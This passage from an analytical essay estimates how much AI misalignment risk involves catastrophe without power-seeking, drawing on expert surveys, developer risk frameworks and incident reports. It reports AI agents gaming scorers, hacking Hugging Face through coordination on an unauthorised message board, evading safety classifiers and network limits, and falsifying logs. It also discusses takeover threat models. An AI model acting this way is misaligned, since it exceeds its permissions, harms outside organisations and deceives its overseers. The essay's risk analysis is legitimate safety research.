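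Neither Metaculus's threshold nor the tournament's separates permanent disasters from those that humanity recovers from. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an essay that discusses the Metaculus series, puts the probability of an existential catastrophe related to artificial general intelligence at 11.7 per cent and that of a recoverable one at 14.3 per cent, for a total of 26 per cent. On those figures, more than half of the catastrophes would be outside both P and N, however many people they killed.

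## Surveys that divide the risk among scenarios

A few surveys ask which kind of disaster is most likely, not just how likely disaster is overall. The most useful of these for estimating N dates from August 2020 and is reported in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021). It was sent to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, of whom 75 replied. The survey asked them to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to say how likely each of five scenarios was to have caused it. A sixth option, "other scenarios", covered everything else.

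Answers of this kind don't depend on how likely the respondent thinks a catastrophe is. A researcher who puts the total risk at 1 per cent can divide it in the same way as one who puts it at 50 per cent. This makes the answers suitable for estimating the accident share, although the total here includes war and misuse and so is larger than M.

The same respondents' median estimate of the total risk was 10 per cent, the figure that Bensinger found so low compared with the results of his own survey. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, also gives medians of about 5 per cent for the next 50 years and about 25 per cent if nobody made a directed effort to prevent a catastrophe. The 10 per cent covers war, misuse and catastrophes with survivors as well as extinction caused by unaligned AI, although the post treats it as the chance of that extinction alone. The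 median for misaligned AI therefore can't be higher than 10 per cent and is probably a good deal lower.

### The five scenarios

Two of the scenarios come from Christiano's essay *What failure looks like*. The right-hand column shows where each scenario belongs:

| Scenario | What happens | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of dominating the world, and the future contains very little that humans value | P |
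| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future | P |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | AI systems pursue easily measured goals instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some influence over the future | P or N |
| War | Developments in AI make a war between humans worse, and people's deliberate use of weapons causes the catastrophe | Outside M |
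| Misuse | Someone intentionally misuses AI, other than in such a war | Outside M |

Clarke and colleagues referred respondents to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and few readers of that book would have pictured a system that made no attempt to take over, although the first scenario, read very literally, requires only a system capable of dominating the world. The word "hostile" also fits a reckless agent badly, because such an agent is indifferent to people.

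Part 1 of *What failure looks like* is the hard scenario to classify, because its systems are misaligned but are not described as seeking power. Their objectives reward something measurable that people only partly care about. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* gives the example of a robot police officer told to reduce the crime rate. The robot makes it as hard as possible for people to report crimes, then deceives everyone involved so that they don't close the loophole.

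The first half of this story belongs to N. In the second half, the robot misleads people to stop them from correcting it, which Carlsmith counts as power-seeking. The same change separates the second version of the chemical-plant case from the third, the one with the falsified temperature log. Many systems with easily measured goals might do the same as the robot, because controlling a measurement is often easier than improving what it measures. Carlsmith has said that his analysis also applies to stories like this one, provided the systems end up seeking power.

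Clarke and colleagues told respondents to exclude from part 1 any case in which the "Superintelligence" scenario or part 2 also occurred. This removes the most obvious power-seeking, but not power-seeking by a system like the robot, which nobody trained to seek influence and which isn't dominating the world. The probability for part 1 therefore combines N with some of P.

It may not contain all of N, either. Suppose again that copies of the cost-cutting agent from version two cause human extinction through chemical releases worldwide. The cause fits part 1, because cost is an easily measured goal. But "permanently lose some influence over the future" is an odd description of human extinction, so a respondent who thought of such a disaster might well have put it under "other scenarios".

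### How the researchers divided the risk

All five named scenarios received similar probabilities on average, and "other scenarios" received the most (in per cent):

| | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the five named scenarios | 10 to 12.5 | 15 to 18 |
| Other scenarios | 20 | 25 |

The median total for the first three scenarios, which involve misaligned AI, was 50 per cent, although the three separate medians add up to at most 37.5 per cent. Clarke and colleagues asked respondents to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so the figures for different scenarios may come from different people.

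Few respondents thought the scenarios were about equally likely. Sixty-four per cent gave 10 per cent or less to at least three of them, and at least one respondent gave each scenario 70 per cent or more. For "Superintelligence", the middle half of the answers ranged from 5 to 20 per cent. The average difference from the mean was between 9 and 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. It would have been about 28 points if the respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option.

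Respondents weren't confident in their answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0, "completely uncertain", to 6, as certain as about a fair die. Their jobs may have influenced their answers a little. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports that people who worked on policy were somewhat more worried about war and misuse, while people in technical work were somewhat more worried about AI systems that optimise for the wrong thing. The difference was roughly like that between 10 and 15 per cent.

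Sixty-nine per cent of respondents also said they had lowered their probability for "Superintelligence" since entering the field. Clarke and colleagues point out that this could be because other scenarios had come to seem more likely, not because this one had come to seem less plausible. In 2020 hardly anyone used AI agents that carried out long tasks by themselves, so respondents had no real cases of recklessness like those in Anthropic's system cards to consider. Their answers are a poor guide to what they would say now.

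### What the "other" answers describe

Some respondents explained what they meant by "other scenarios". According to Clarke and colleagues, most of these ideas had no public write-up, and nobody had explored the rest in as much detail as the named scenarios. At least a few were variations on the three scenarios about misaligned AI, so some respondents who chose "other" had a takeover in mind.

The fullest public account comes from Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, who had access to all of the written answers. He identifies several themes, which differ in how close they come to N:

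| Theme in the written answers | Relation to N |
|---|---|
| AI systems optimise the goals people gave them, look aligned and cause harm nobody expected | Close to the definition of N, but also to part 1 |
| Automation makes critical infrastructure fragile and leads to crises | N if flawed objectives cause the crises, but not if the systems are merely unreliable |
| AI systems run things without human oversight, like a bureaucracy | N if misaligned systems receive control without seeking it |
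| Values, institutions and human abilities gradually erode | Mostly outside M, since people could cause this with AI systems that do what they ask |
| AI makes a very bad social order permanent | Mostly misuse |

At least one theme therefore describes N almost exactly, and two others could include it. This is good evidence that by 2020 some AI safety researchers had thought of catastrophes without power-seeking and considered them worth mentioning. We can't tell how much probability they gave these catastrophes, because Martin doesn't say how many answers fell under each theme, and a respondent who gave 40 per cent to "other" may have written about three different disasters.

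Martin has no category for reckless agents. He contrasts "misuse risks", which arise from human decisions, with "accident risks", such as a takeover by a power-seeking AI system. Accidents in his sense are mostly P. He sets aside catastrophes in which an AI system clearly works against its operators' decisions, and spreads the answers about unexpected harm over several of his own categories, mainly "decay", in which AI makes civilisation more fragile without a single war or takeover.

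Martin rates decay as highly plausible but only low to moderate in severity, because it has "no obvious path to existential catastrophe" unless dangerous weapons also spread. This applies the containment argument to society as a whole. In one of his stories, hackers attack a country's financial system with a virus, which then makes AI systems elsewhere behave destructively. Tens of millions of people lose access to their money, but experts slowly rebuild. Martin calls his ratings initial intuitions, not the result of rigorous analysis, so they add one informed opinion to Carlsmith's.

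Clarke and colleagues published only an abbreviated version of their results and said they might release the rest later. They wrote a full paper, which some other researchers have read, but neither it nor the written answers appear to have been published. If the answers were available, somebody could sort them into P, N and everything else.

### Overlapping scenarios and a broad definition

Clarke and colleagues list overlap between scenarios as a limitation of the survey. Suppose two countries fight a war over AI, and one of them gives an AI system control of its missiles with a crude measure of success as its objective. The system launches them all because that scores well. This disaster partly fits both the war scenario and part 1, and respondents had to decide for themselves whether to count such a case under one, both or "other".

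Another problem is the survey's definition, which counted any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. In the discussion of the results, a reader pointed out that this seems to include a nuclear war in 2050 that happens because nobody built an aligned AI system to prevent it. Clarke and colleagues confirmed that they meant to include such cases, but agreed that the instructions should have made this clear. One respondent remembered being unsure how to treat them.

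That war would not fit the survey's war scenario, which covers only catastrophes that would not have happened without developments in AI. It would have to go under "other", along with every other disaster that better use of AI might have prevented. Clarke and colleagues guessed that most participants hadn't thought of this, in which case it made little difference to the results. For any who had, "other" could be large without containing any N.

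Clarke and colleagues said that they would do many things differently if they ran the survey again, and advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They wanted to learn which scenarios researchers considered plausible, and the categories were good enough for that. To separate catastrophes without power-seeking from those with it, the survey would have needed a scenario that covered only catastrophes without power-seeking.

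### AI Impacts' ratings of concern

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in an AI Impacts survey and later regretted it, complained to Scientific American that the survey emphasised human extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" this would happen. The 2023 survey did ask about particular scenarios, but in separate questions that didn't involve probabilities. For these, 1,345 researchers rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years.

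The list below gives the share of respondents who thought that "substantial" or "extreme" concern was appropriate for each of the top five, as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports them:

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern (%) |
|---|---|
| AI spreads false information, such as deepfakes | 86 |
| AI manipulates large-scale trends in public opinion | 79 |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73 |
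| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73 |
| AI makes economic inequality worse | 71 |

Two of the other scenarios concern misaligned AI. The blogger Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls them "AI has its goals set wrong" and "AIs with wrong goals become powerful". Neither was in the top five, so neither can have scored above 71 per cent, and every scenario on the list scored above 30. The survey paper also counts six scenarios that more than half of the respondents rated this highly. Five of these are the top five, so at most one of the two scenarios about wrong goals can be among the six.

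The two scenarios resemble N and P, since only the second mentions power, but each includes cases of both. The first covers P as well as N because an AI system with wrongly set goals might well seek power. The second covers some of N because systems can become powerful when people hand them more and more responsibility. If researchers had been more concerned about the first scenario, that could have been simply because it is broader.

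A rating of concern isn't a probability in any case. As the survey paper acknowledges, respondents may have found a scenario concerning because it seemed especially disastrous, especially likely, or both, and their answers don't show which. Two invented scenarios make the problem clearer:

| Scenario | Probability within 30 years | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes set off riots | 90% | 10,000 | 9,000 |
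| Reckless agents kill everyone | 0.01% | 8 billion | 800,000 |

Two respondents could agree on every number in the table and still give opposite ratings, because one who goes by likelihood will be more concerned about the riots, while one who goes by expected deaths will be more concerned about the reckless agents. The published percentages also count people rather than measure how worried they are. And because the ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total, they can't be used as shares of one.

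Zvi doubts that the ratings reflect what respondents believed about catastrophe. He says that anyone who sees a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be extremely concerned, yet the same group put deepfakes at the top of their concerns. He suggests that they may have been thinking of present-day AI when they rated concern and of far more capable systems when they estimated extinction. The thirty-year period doesn't explain the mismatch, because it ran to about 2053, and the respondents as a group gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047. According to Portfolio, that date was 2042 in the next round, from December 2024.

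### Power-seeking and unexpected methods

Another part of the 2023 survey comes closer to comparing recklessness with power-seeking. About 650 researchers judged how likely at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 were to have each of eleven traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait for which the median answer was below an even chance. By contrast, 82 per cent thought it likely or very likely that some of these systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 69 per cent that some would often behave in ways that surprise humans.

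Unexpected ways to cut costs can be dangerous, like disabling a chemical plant's refrigeration, or harmless, like finding a cheaper supplier. The answers suggest that these researchers expected behaviour that could turn reckless to be more common than power-seeking, which makes serious harm without power-seeking more likely. The answers aren't evidence about whether humans could contain that harm. Even rare power-seeking could also matter, since a single system could be enough for a takeover.

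The survey also asked about an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which combines N and P. Russell says that a system optimising for some variables will often set others to extreme values, even if people care about them. The temperature of the tank in the chemical-plant case is one such variable. He also says that a sufficiently capable system will prefer to continue existing and acquire resources, which is the convergence argument. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 54 per cent of 1,322 respondents thought the argument pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. A respondent could have given either answer because of only one half of the argument.

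### Scenario surveys from 2026

More recent surveys cover a wider range of dangers, but they are no better at isolating N. In June 2026 MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative published a study in which 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 categories of AI risk. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and revised their answers, a procedure known as the Delphi method. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the panel judged 18 of the 24 categories more than 10 per cent likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030.

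These probabilities aren't shares of a total either. They add up to more than 180 per cent because the 18 categories can overlap or occur together. The study's threshold for a catastrophe was also far below an existential one: a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Carlsmith puts the cost of Hurricane Katrina at more than $100 billion. A reckless agent could plausibly cause $100 billion in losses by 2030, but humanity would almost certainly recover.

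The panel rated dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, competitive dynamics and false information as the most severe categories. None specifically describes an accident. "Dangerous capabilities" is the most likely to include one, but NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* describes what appears to be this category with examples such as deception, manipulation and self-replication. A category based on what AI systems can do groups careless systems with power-seeking ones and with systems that criminals direct. One panellist did worry about a scenario closer to N, in which hundreds of linked agents operate across several continents and nobody can audit them or know what they are doing.

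In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers to name the main danger of the next ten years. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 37.9 per cent chose malicious use and 28.2 per cent chose economic and political effects. Fewer chose alignment problems, meaning systems that pursue goals contrary to human intentions. That option includes both N and P. Because respondents could choose only one danger, the percentages measure how many people put each danger first. If all 103 had considered malicious use slightly more dangerous than misaligned AI, it would have scored 100 per cent and alignment problems zero.

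## Risk assessments by AI developers and expert bodies

AI companies and expert panels also assess catastrophic risk, but they seldom estimate its probability. They sort possible disasters into categories and describe in words how worrying each one is. Their categories differ so much that the same reckless agent can count as misalignment in one document and as a reliability problem in another.

### Three sets of categories

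Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plan to prevent severe harm from AI, meaning incidents serious enough to "significantly harm humanity". They describe four areas of risk. Misuse is harm that a user intends and the developer does not. Misalignment is harm that the AI system knowingly causes against the developer's intent. Mistakes are harms that the system causes without knowing that it will. For example, an agent running a power grid might burn out a transmission line that it doesn't know needs maintenance. Structural risks come from interactions between many people, organisations or AI systems, where correcting any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

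In the chemical-plant case, the agent that misread a sensor (version one) made a mistake in this sense. The agent that predicted the gas leak and ignored it (version two) was misaligned, and so was the one that also falsified the temperature log (version three). Under Shah and colleagues' definition, a system can be misaligned without hiding anything.

Other reckless agents are harder to classify as misaligned or mistaken. Suppose that training rewarded an agent only for low costs, so it never worked out what would happen to the town. Under Shah and colleagues' fuller definition, this agent was misaligned even though it didn't know about the harm in the ordinary sense. They use "know" very broadly, and they count harm as misalignment if it has "intrinsic reasons", which are factors present in the system or its training, such as a faulty reward. But they would call it a mistake if a system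 designed a new compound without foreseeing its destructive properties. Reckless agents can therefore fall into either category, depending roughly on whether the harm came from their training or from facts they lacked.

The split matters because Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of the rest of their paper, finding it "relatively implausible" that a mistake by itself would do severe harm. They argue that ordinary safety engineering already makes severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and that defences against deliberate attackers should also stop accidents. They make exceptions for AI systems doing scientific research, which might develop a dangerous technology without recognising the danger, and for armed forces, which competition might push to use AI where the stakes are extreme. This does not estimate N, because version two and many agents like it belong under misalignment.

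Within misalignment, Shah and colleagues are most concerned about a system that pursues a long-term goal, knows that people don't want it to, and deliberately disempowers them. Such a catastrophe belongs to P. They think misalignment is easier to identify and address in systems without long-term goals. They propose, among other things, that an overseer ask a system about the main side effects of its plan. The version-two agent hides nothing, so it would presumably mention the gas. This proposal resembles Carlsmith's containment argument and has the same limitation, since it works only if somebody asks in time.

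*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), written for the non-profit Center for AI Safety, sorts dangers by source: malicious use, competitive pressure to deploy unsafe AI, accidents in organisations, and "rogue AIs" that pursue goals against human interests. At least two of these categories include reckless agents.

One of the risks Hendrycks and colleagues describe is rogue AIs, which includes "proxy gaming", where a system pursues a measurable stand-in for the real goal. OpenAI once trained an agent to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets. The agent circled back to the same three targets instead of finishing the race, even as it crashed into other boats and set its own on fire. In the worst case, Hendrycks and colleagues warn, a very powerful agent might optimise a flawed objective "without regard for human life", which is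 close to a definition of recklessness.

The other is organisational accidents. During a code clean-up, OpenAI researchers accidentally reversed the sign of a reward, and a model that was meant to learn to write uplifting text learned overnight to write hateful and sexually explicit text instead. This human error gave the system the wrong objective. If a similar error led to an existential catastrophe without power-seeking, it would be part of N.

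Hendrycks and colleagues treat power-seeking as one of several ways AI systems could go rogue. They also describe humans gradually ceding control to groups of AI systems that start to misbehave years later, when it may be too late to regain it. They consider this as much of an existential risk as a violent struggle. The overview therefore includes N more explicitly than the DeepMind paper does. It doesn't help much in estimating the size of N, because it surveys what could go wrong and includes unlikely catastrophes along with likely ones.

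*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for governments, with guidance from more than 100 experts. It divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions (reliability failures and loss of control) and systemic risks. In a loss-of-control scenario, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts find such scenarios implausible, while others think they could end in human extinction.

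The report concentrates on "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight. This would require abilities such as deceiving people and evading monitoring, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives the system the opportunity. The version-two agent needs only the setting. It belongs under reliability, which the report defines as how far a system functions as its developer or user intended.

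Most of the report's examples of unreliability are failures of competence, such as citing court cases that don't exist or writing faulty code, but its concerns about agents apply equally to recklessness. Agents can do harm before a human can intervene, and agents built on the same model may fail in the same way at the same time. These are two of the conditions under which containment fails. Bengio and colleagues add that there is little evidence so far of such shared failures in systems in use.

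A society that depended on reckless agents might also suffer "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they can no longer steer events. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* presented active and passive loss of control as versions of the same concern. The 2026 edition sets the passive kind aside in a footnote and partly covers similar scenarios under human autonomy, which it classes as a systemic risk. The risks from reckless agents could therefore fall into two of that edition's three main groups.

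The three versions of the chemical-plant case show where each document draws its lines:

| | Version one: misreads a sensor | Version two: ignores the leak | Version three: also falsifies the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Mistake | Misalignment | Misalignment |
| Center for AI Safety | Organisational accident | Rogue AI, perhaps also organisational accident | Rogue AI |
| International report, 2026 | Reliability failure | Reliability failure | Active loss of control, if severe enough |

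DeepMind separates version one from version two, and the international report separates version two from version three. The international report's line is close to the one between N and P, but its reliability category also includes every false answer from a chatbot. Assigning probabilities to DeepMind's categories and summing them would not give N either because, as Shah and colleagues say, the categories overlap and don't cover every risk.

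### What the developers rate

Anthropic goes further and rates the risk from its own models, though in words rather than numbers. Its report on Claude Opus 4.6 defines "sabotage risk" as the risk that a model's autonomous actions contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes. Anthropic rates this risk as very low but not negligible. The definition excludes threats in which intentional harm by humans plays a central role, so it is closer to M than most survey questions are.

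Taken literally, the definition covers reckless agents, because it doesn't mention a motive. But "sabotage" suggests deliberate harm, and so do the routes to catastrophe that the company examines. A broader risk report from Anthropic includes sabotage of research at other AI developers and sabotage of decisions in major governments. According to *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card*, a post on LessWrong, the assessment of Opus 4.8 added both of these routes to the ones Anthropic had considered for Mythos Preview. The broader report also has a section on "other pathways", where an agent that causes damage through carelessness would most likely fit. N may therefore end up in the leftover category, as in the surveys that divide the risk among scenarios.

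Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, describes the relevant threat as misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. Such systems meet three conditions: people rely on them heavily, they have extensive access to sensitive assets, and they have at least a moderate capacity to act autonomously towards goals and to conceal what they do. The last condition concerns capability, so a model that could deceive its operators would meet it even if it destroyed something openly. The condition would exclude a simpler agent that ran thousands of chemical plants but could not deceive anyone, even if that agent caused great damage.

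The ratings measure catastrophic harm, which need not be existential. They also concern particular models under Anthropic's current safeguards, while most forecasts in earlier sections cover all AI systems until 2070 or 2100. A forecaster could, without contradiction, call the risk from Opus 5 very low and put M at 10 per cent for the century.

Some of the evidence behind the July rating concerns conduct that resembles recklessness. While monitoring its staff's use of Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, tried to gain illegitimate access to a service. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it monitored, which could still mean up to 1,000 incidents in ten million outputs. The company says the model was trying to complete the user's task and not pursuing any independent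 goal.

Anthropic also reports that its monitoring found no malicious actions or evasion of oversight. The company evidently doesn't count getting around a safety classifier as evading oversight, although a stricter assessor might. In Carlsmith's terms, the attempts to gain access could count as power-seeking on a very small scale, even though the access was only for the model's task.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is organised around what models can do. It tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement that could lead to severe harm, and it lists others for further research, including long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards. It has no category for reckless agents, because recklessness is a tendency, not an ability. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions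 of dollars in economic damage. The original chemical-plant disaster, with several thousand dead in one town, would meet that standard, so a rating on this scale would be of little use for estimating existential risk.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research then spent a total of six days investigating on OpenAI's premises. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than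 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

METR judged that the main motive for the attack seemed to be understanding how the test was scored. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary that shares the report's title, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, says that the agents worked for days to get the scorer to accept answers they had obtained by cheating. This account of the motive is a reconstruction, because the investigators had limited time and 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined were fakes. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter criticised OpenAI for setting very restrictive terms of access and then taking full credit for an independent investigation.

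The attack fits Carlsmith's account of power-seeking, even though the agents apparently just wanted a high score. Hacking is one of his examples, and an agent can seek power without wanting it for its own sake. These agents gained access that nobody had meant them to have and used it to pursue their score. They were also reckless, because they disregarded the company whose systems they broke into. If a catastrophe had followed, the convention for mixed cases would have assigned it to P.

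The attack therefore gives some support to the convergence argument. It doesn't show that the agents would have resisted shutdown or tried to keep their access after achieving their goals. It also provides little evidence about less capable agents, or about agents that can complete their tasks with less effort by doing damage than by gaining access.

The institutional categories give different answers:

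| Categories | Where the attack fits best |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Misalignment, if the agents knew that OpenAI did not want this |
| Center for AI Safety | Rogue AI through proxy gaming, with an organisational failure to keep the agents isolated |
| International report, 2026 | Reliability failure, with some features of active loss of control |
| P or N, if it had led to existential catastrophe | P |

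One agent declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious. This is the most informative detail for DeepMind's test, because it shows that at least one agent could tell the attack was wrong, which makes it hard to describe the others' conduct as an innocent mistake. The attack is probably not a structural risk either, even though it involved multiple agents, because DeepMind reserves that category for harms that no single system's alignment would have prevented, and better-aligned agents would probably not have attacked.

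The international report lists unwanted collusion between agents among reliability problems. The July attack would not count as a full loss of control under the report, because people regained control without extreme difficulty. But the agents deceived the scorer, and the report includes deception among the abilities that make loss of control possible. When the report came out in February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that researchers had seen only rudimentary forms of such behaviour, in specific laboratory settings. The attack also began in a test but reached a real company.

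Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators in a personal capacity, calls the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. A warning shot is useful evidence only if people can tell what the danger is. Agents that will break into a company to get a better test score might do great damage through indifference, which would increase N, or they might learn that gaining access and hiding it works, which would increase P.

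### A change from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic had begun to shift its ratings before the attack. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, from 30 June, says that the model poses very low alignment risk, though higher than earlier Sonnet models. The July card for Opus 5, as quoted in Zvi's *Claude Opus 5*, also describes the risk as very low but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview.

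In the card it released in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from very low to low. The company attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. These may include Anthropic's own disclosure, reported by Anadolu Agency at the end of July, that Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

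Nobody can convert this change into percentage points, because the company doesn't say what range of probabilities each word covers. But uncertainty alone can raise a risk estimate considerably. Suppose an assessor thinks that a model probably carries a 0.01 per cent risk of catastrophe, but that an undetected flaw would make it 1 per cent. If the chance of such a flaw is one in ten, the overall risk is about 0.11 per cent. If an incident elsewhere raises that chance to one in five, the overall risk nearly doubles to 0.21 per cent, even though the assessor still thinks the model is probably sound.

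The revised rating also doesn't show whether Anthropic now expects more power-seeking or more recklessness. The incidents the company cites could be evidence of either. If the Hugging Face attack was one of those incidents, Anthropic raised a rating based largely on sabotage partly because of conduct aimed at a test score. That would be reasonable if models that ignore limits to complete a task are also more likely to undermine their overseers, but the rating then can't be used to measure P or N alone.

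Better investigations could help distinguish N from P. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to establish whether an agent took active steps to deceive people, whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. An agent that stops once it has its score, hides nothing and accepts correction is evidence for N, while one that would go on to protect its access is evidence for P. METR's team had six days at OpenAI, but it expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

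## What share of the risk can be calculated

A rating of "low" can't be used in a calculation, so any figure for the accident share has to come from the forecasts and surveys. The share is s = N / (P + N), where P is the risk of catastrophe through power-seeking and N is the risk of catastrophe without it. Most published estimates give only P, or only a total that includes both, so s could be almost anything. A few breakdowns by scenario lower the upper bound on s, but no published estimate raises the lower bound above zero.

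### Working from Carlsmith's figure

Carlsmith never estimates N, so s cannot be calculated from his report. With his estimate of 5 per cent for P, s would be 0 per cent if N were zero, and 0.5 / (5 + 0.5), or about 9 per cent, if N were 0.5 per cent. With his later estimate of more than 10 per cent for P, the same N of 0.5 per cent would put s below 5 per cent. The accident share, s, can therefore halve because a forecaster becomes more worried about takeovers, even if the danger from reckless agents stays the same.

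It is also possible to work backwards. Rearranging the formula gives N = sP / (1 − s), the size that N must have for the share to reach a given level (all in per cent):

| Estimate of P | N if s is 10 | N if s is 25 | N if s is 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 1 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Carlsmith, 5 | 0.56 | 1.7 | 5 |
| Samotsvety, 25 | 2.8 | 8.3 | 25 |
| Soares, 77 | 8.6 | Impossible | Impossible |

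If a quarter of misalignment risk involves no power-seeking, Carlsmith's original estimate of 5 per cent for a power-seeking catastrophe implies that N, the probability of a misalignment catastrophe without power-seeking, is about 1.7 per cent. Soares's estimate of 77 per cent is incompatible with that share, because N would have to be nearly 26 per cent and only 23 per cent is left.

### An upper bound from the "other" answers

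The survey by Clarke and colleagues is better suited to the calculation, because respondents divided the risk among scenarios. The median was 50 per cent for the three scenarios with misaligned AI together and 20 per cent for "other scenarios". Suppose that all three scenarios belong to P and that every "other" answer described a catastrophe without power-seeking. Then

s = 20 / (50 + 20) ≈ 29 per cent.

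The means give a slightly higher result. The mean for "other" was 25 per cent, and the mean for each named scenario was between 15 and 18, so the three misalignment scenarios add up to between 45 and 54. The share is then between about 32 per cent, or 25 / (54 + 25), and about 36 per cent, or 25 / (45 + 25). The higher figure fits the survey better, because the means for all six options should add up to 100, and they do so only if each named scenario has a mean of 15.

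Neither calculation gives a strict limit for the typical respondent. Medians for different options need not add up to 100, and dividing one by another can give a share that hardly anyone believes, as with these three invented respondents (in per cent):

| | Misaligned AI, three scenarios | Other | War and misuse | "Other" as a share of the first two columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
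| Respondent B | 20 | 20 | 60 | 50 |
| Respondent C | 80 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| Median of column | 50 | 20 | 15 | 50 |
| Mean of column | 50 | 25 | 25 | 35 |

The medians for misaligned AI and "other" are the same as in the real survey, so dividing them gives 29 per cent again. But two of the three respondents put the share at 50 per cent.

Means have a different problem, because they give equal weight to how each respondent divides the risk, however much risk that person sees. Suppose one researcher puts the total risk from AI at 40 per cent and assigns a tenth of it to "other", while a second puts the total at 2 per cent and assigns 60 per cent of it to "other". Their mean share for "other" is 35 per cent. But that category makes up 4 percentage points of the first researcher's total and 1.2 of the second's, which is 5.2 out of a combined 42, or about 12 per cent.

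Assuming that "other" contains only N almost certainly overstates s, because the option covered any catastrophe outside the five named scenarios, whether or not it involved misaligned AI. If half of the 20 per cent is N and the rest has nothing to do with misalignment, s is 10 / 60, or 17 per cent. If only a quarter is N, s is 5 / 55, or 9 per cent.

Part 1 of *What failure looks like*, the scenario about easily measured goals, could belong partly or wholly to N, so the assumption that all three misalignment scenarios belong to P may be too strict. Moving all of part 1 from P to N adds its median of 10 to 12.5 per cent to the numerator and leaves the denominator at 70, which raises the upper bound to between 43 and 46 per cent, or to between 53 and 59 per cent using means. The classification of this scenario therefore affects the upper bound more than the choice between medians and means.

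The lower bound is zero either way, because every "other" answer could describe something outside N, and every system in part 1 could end up deceiving its overseers to protect its score.

### Subtracting one forecast from another

If the same people estimated both M, the whole of misalignment risk, and P, then N would be M minus P. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report come closest to doing this. They gave 6 per cent for extinction or a drastic loss of potential through loss of control of AGI, and 1 per cent for existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI. It would be careless to conclude from these figures that N is 5 per cent and s is 5 / 6, or 83 per cent.

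That result is invalid because the two questions rest on different assumptions. The 6 per cent is conditional on AGI existing by 2070, which the panel considered 40 per cent likely, so the matching unconditional figure is roughly 0.4 × 6, or 2.4 per cent. Using that figure reduces the difference to 1.4 points and the share to 58 per cent.

The 2.4 per cent estimate also covers the period to 2200, while the 1 per cent estimate covers only the period to 2070. Assuming AGI by 2070, a different group of superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the probability of extinction at 1 per cent by 2100 and 3 per cent by 2200. If the extra century triples the risk here too, the 2.4 per cent estimate would be 0.8 per cent by 2100. That is less than the panel's figure for power-seeking alone, so N would be negative.

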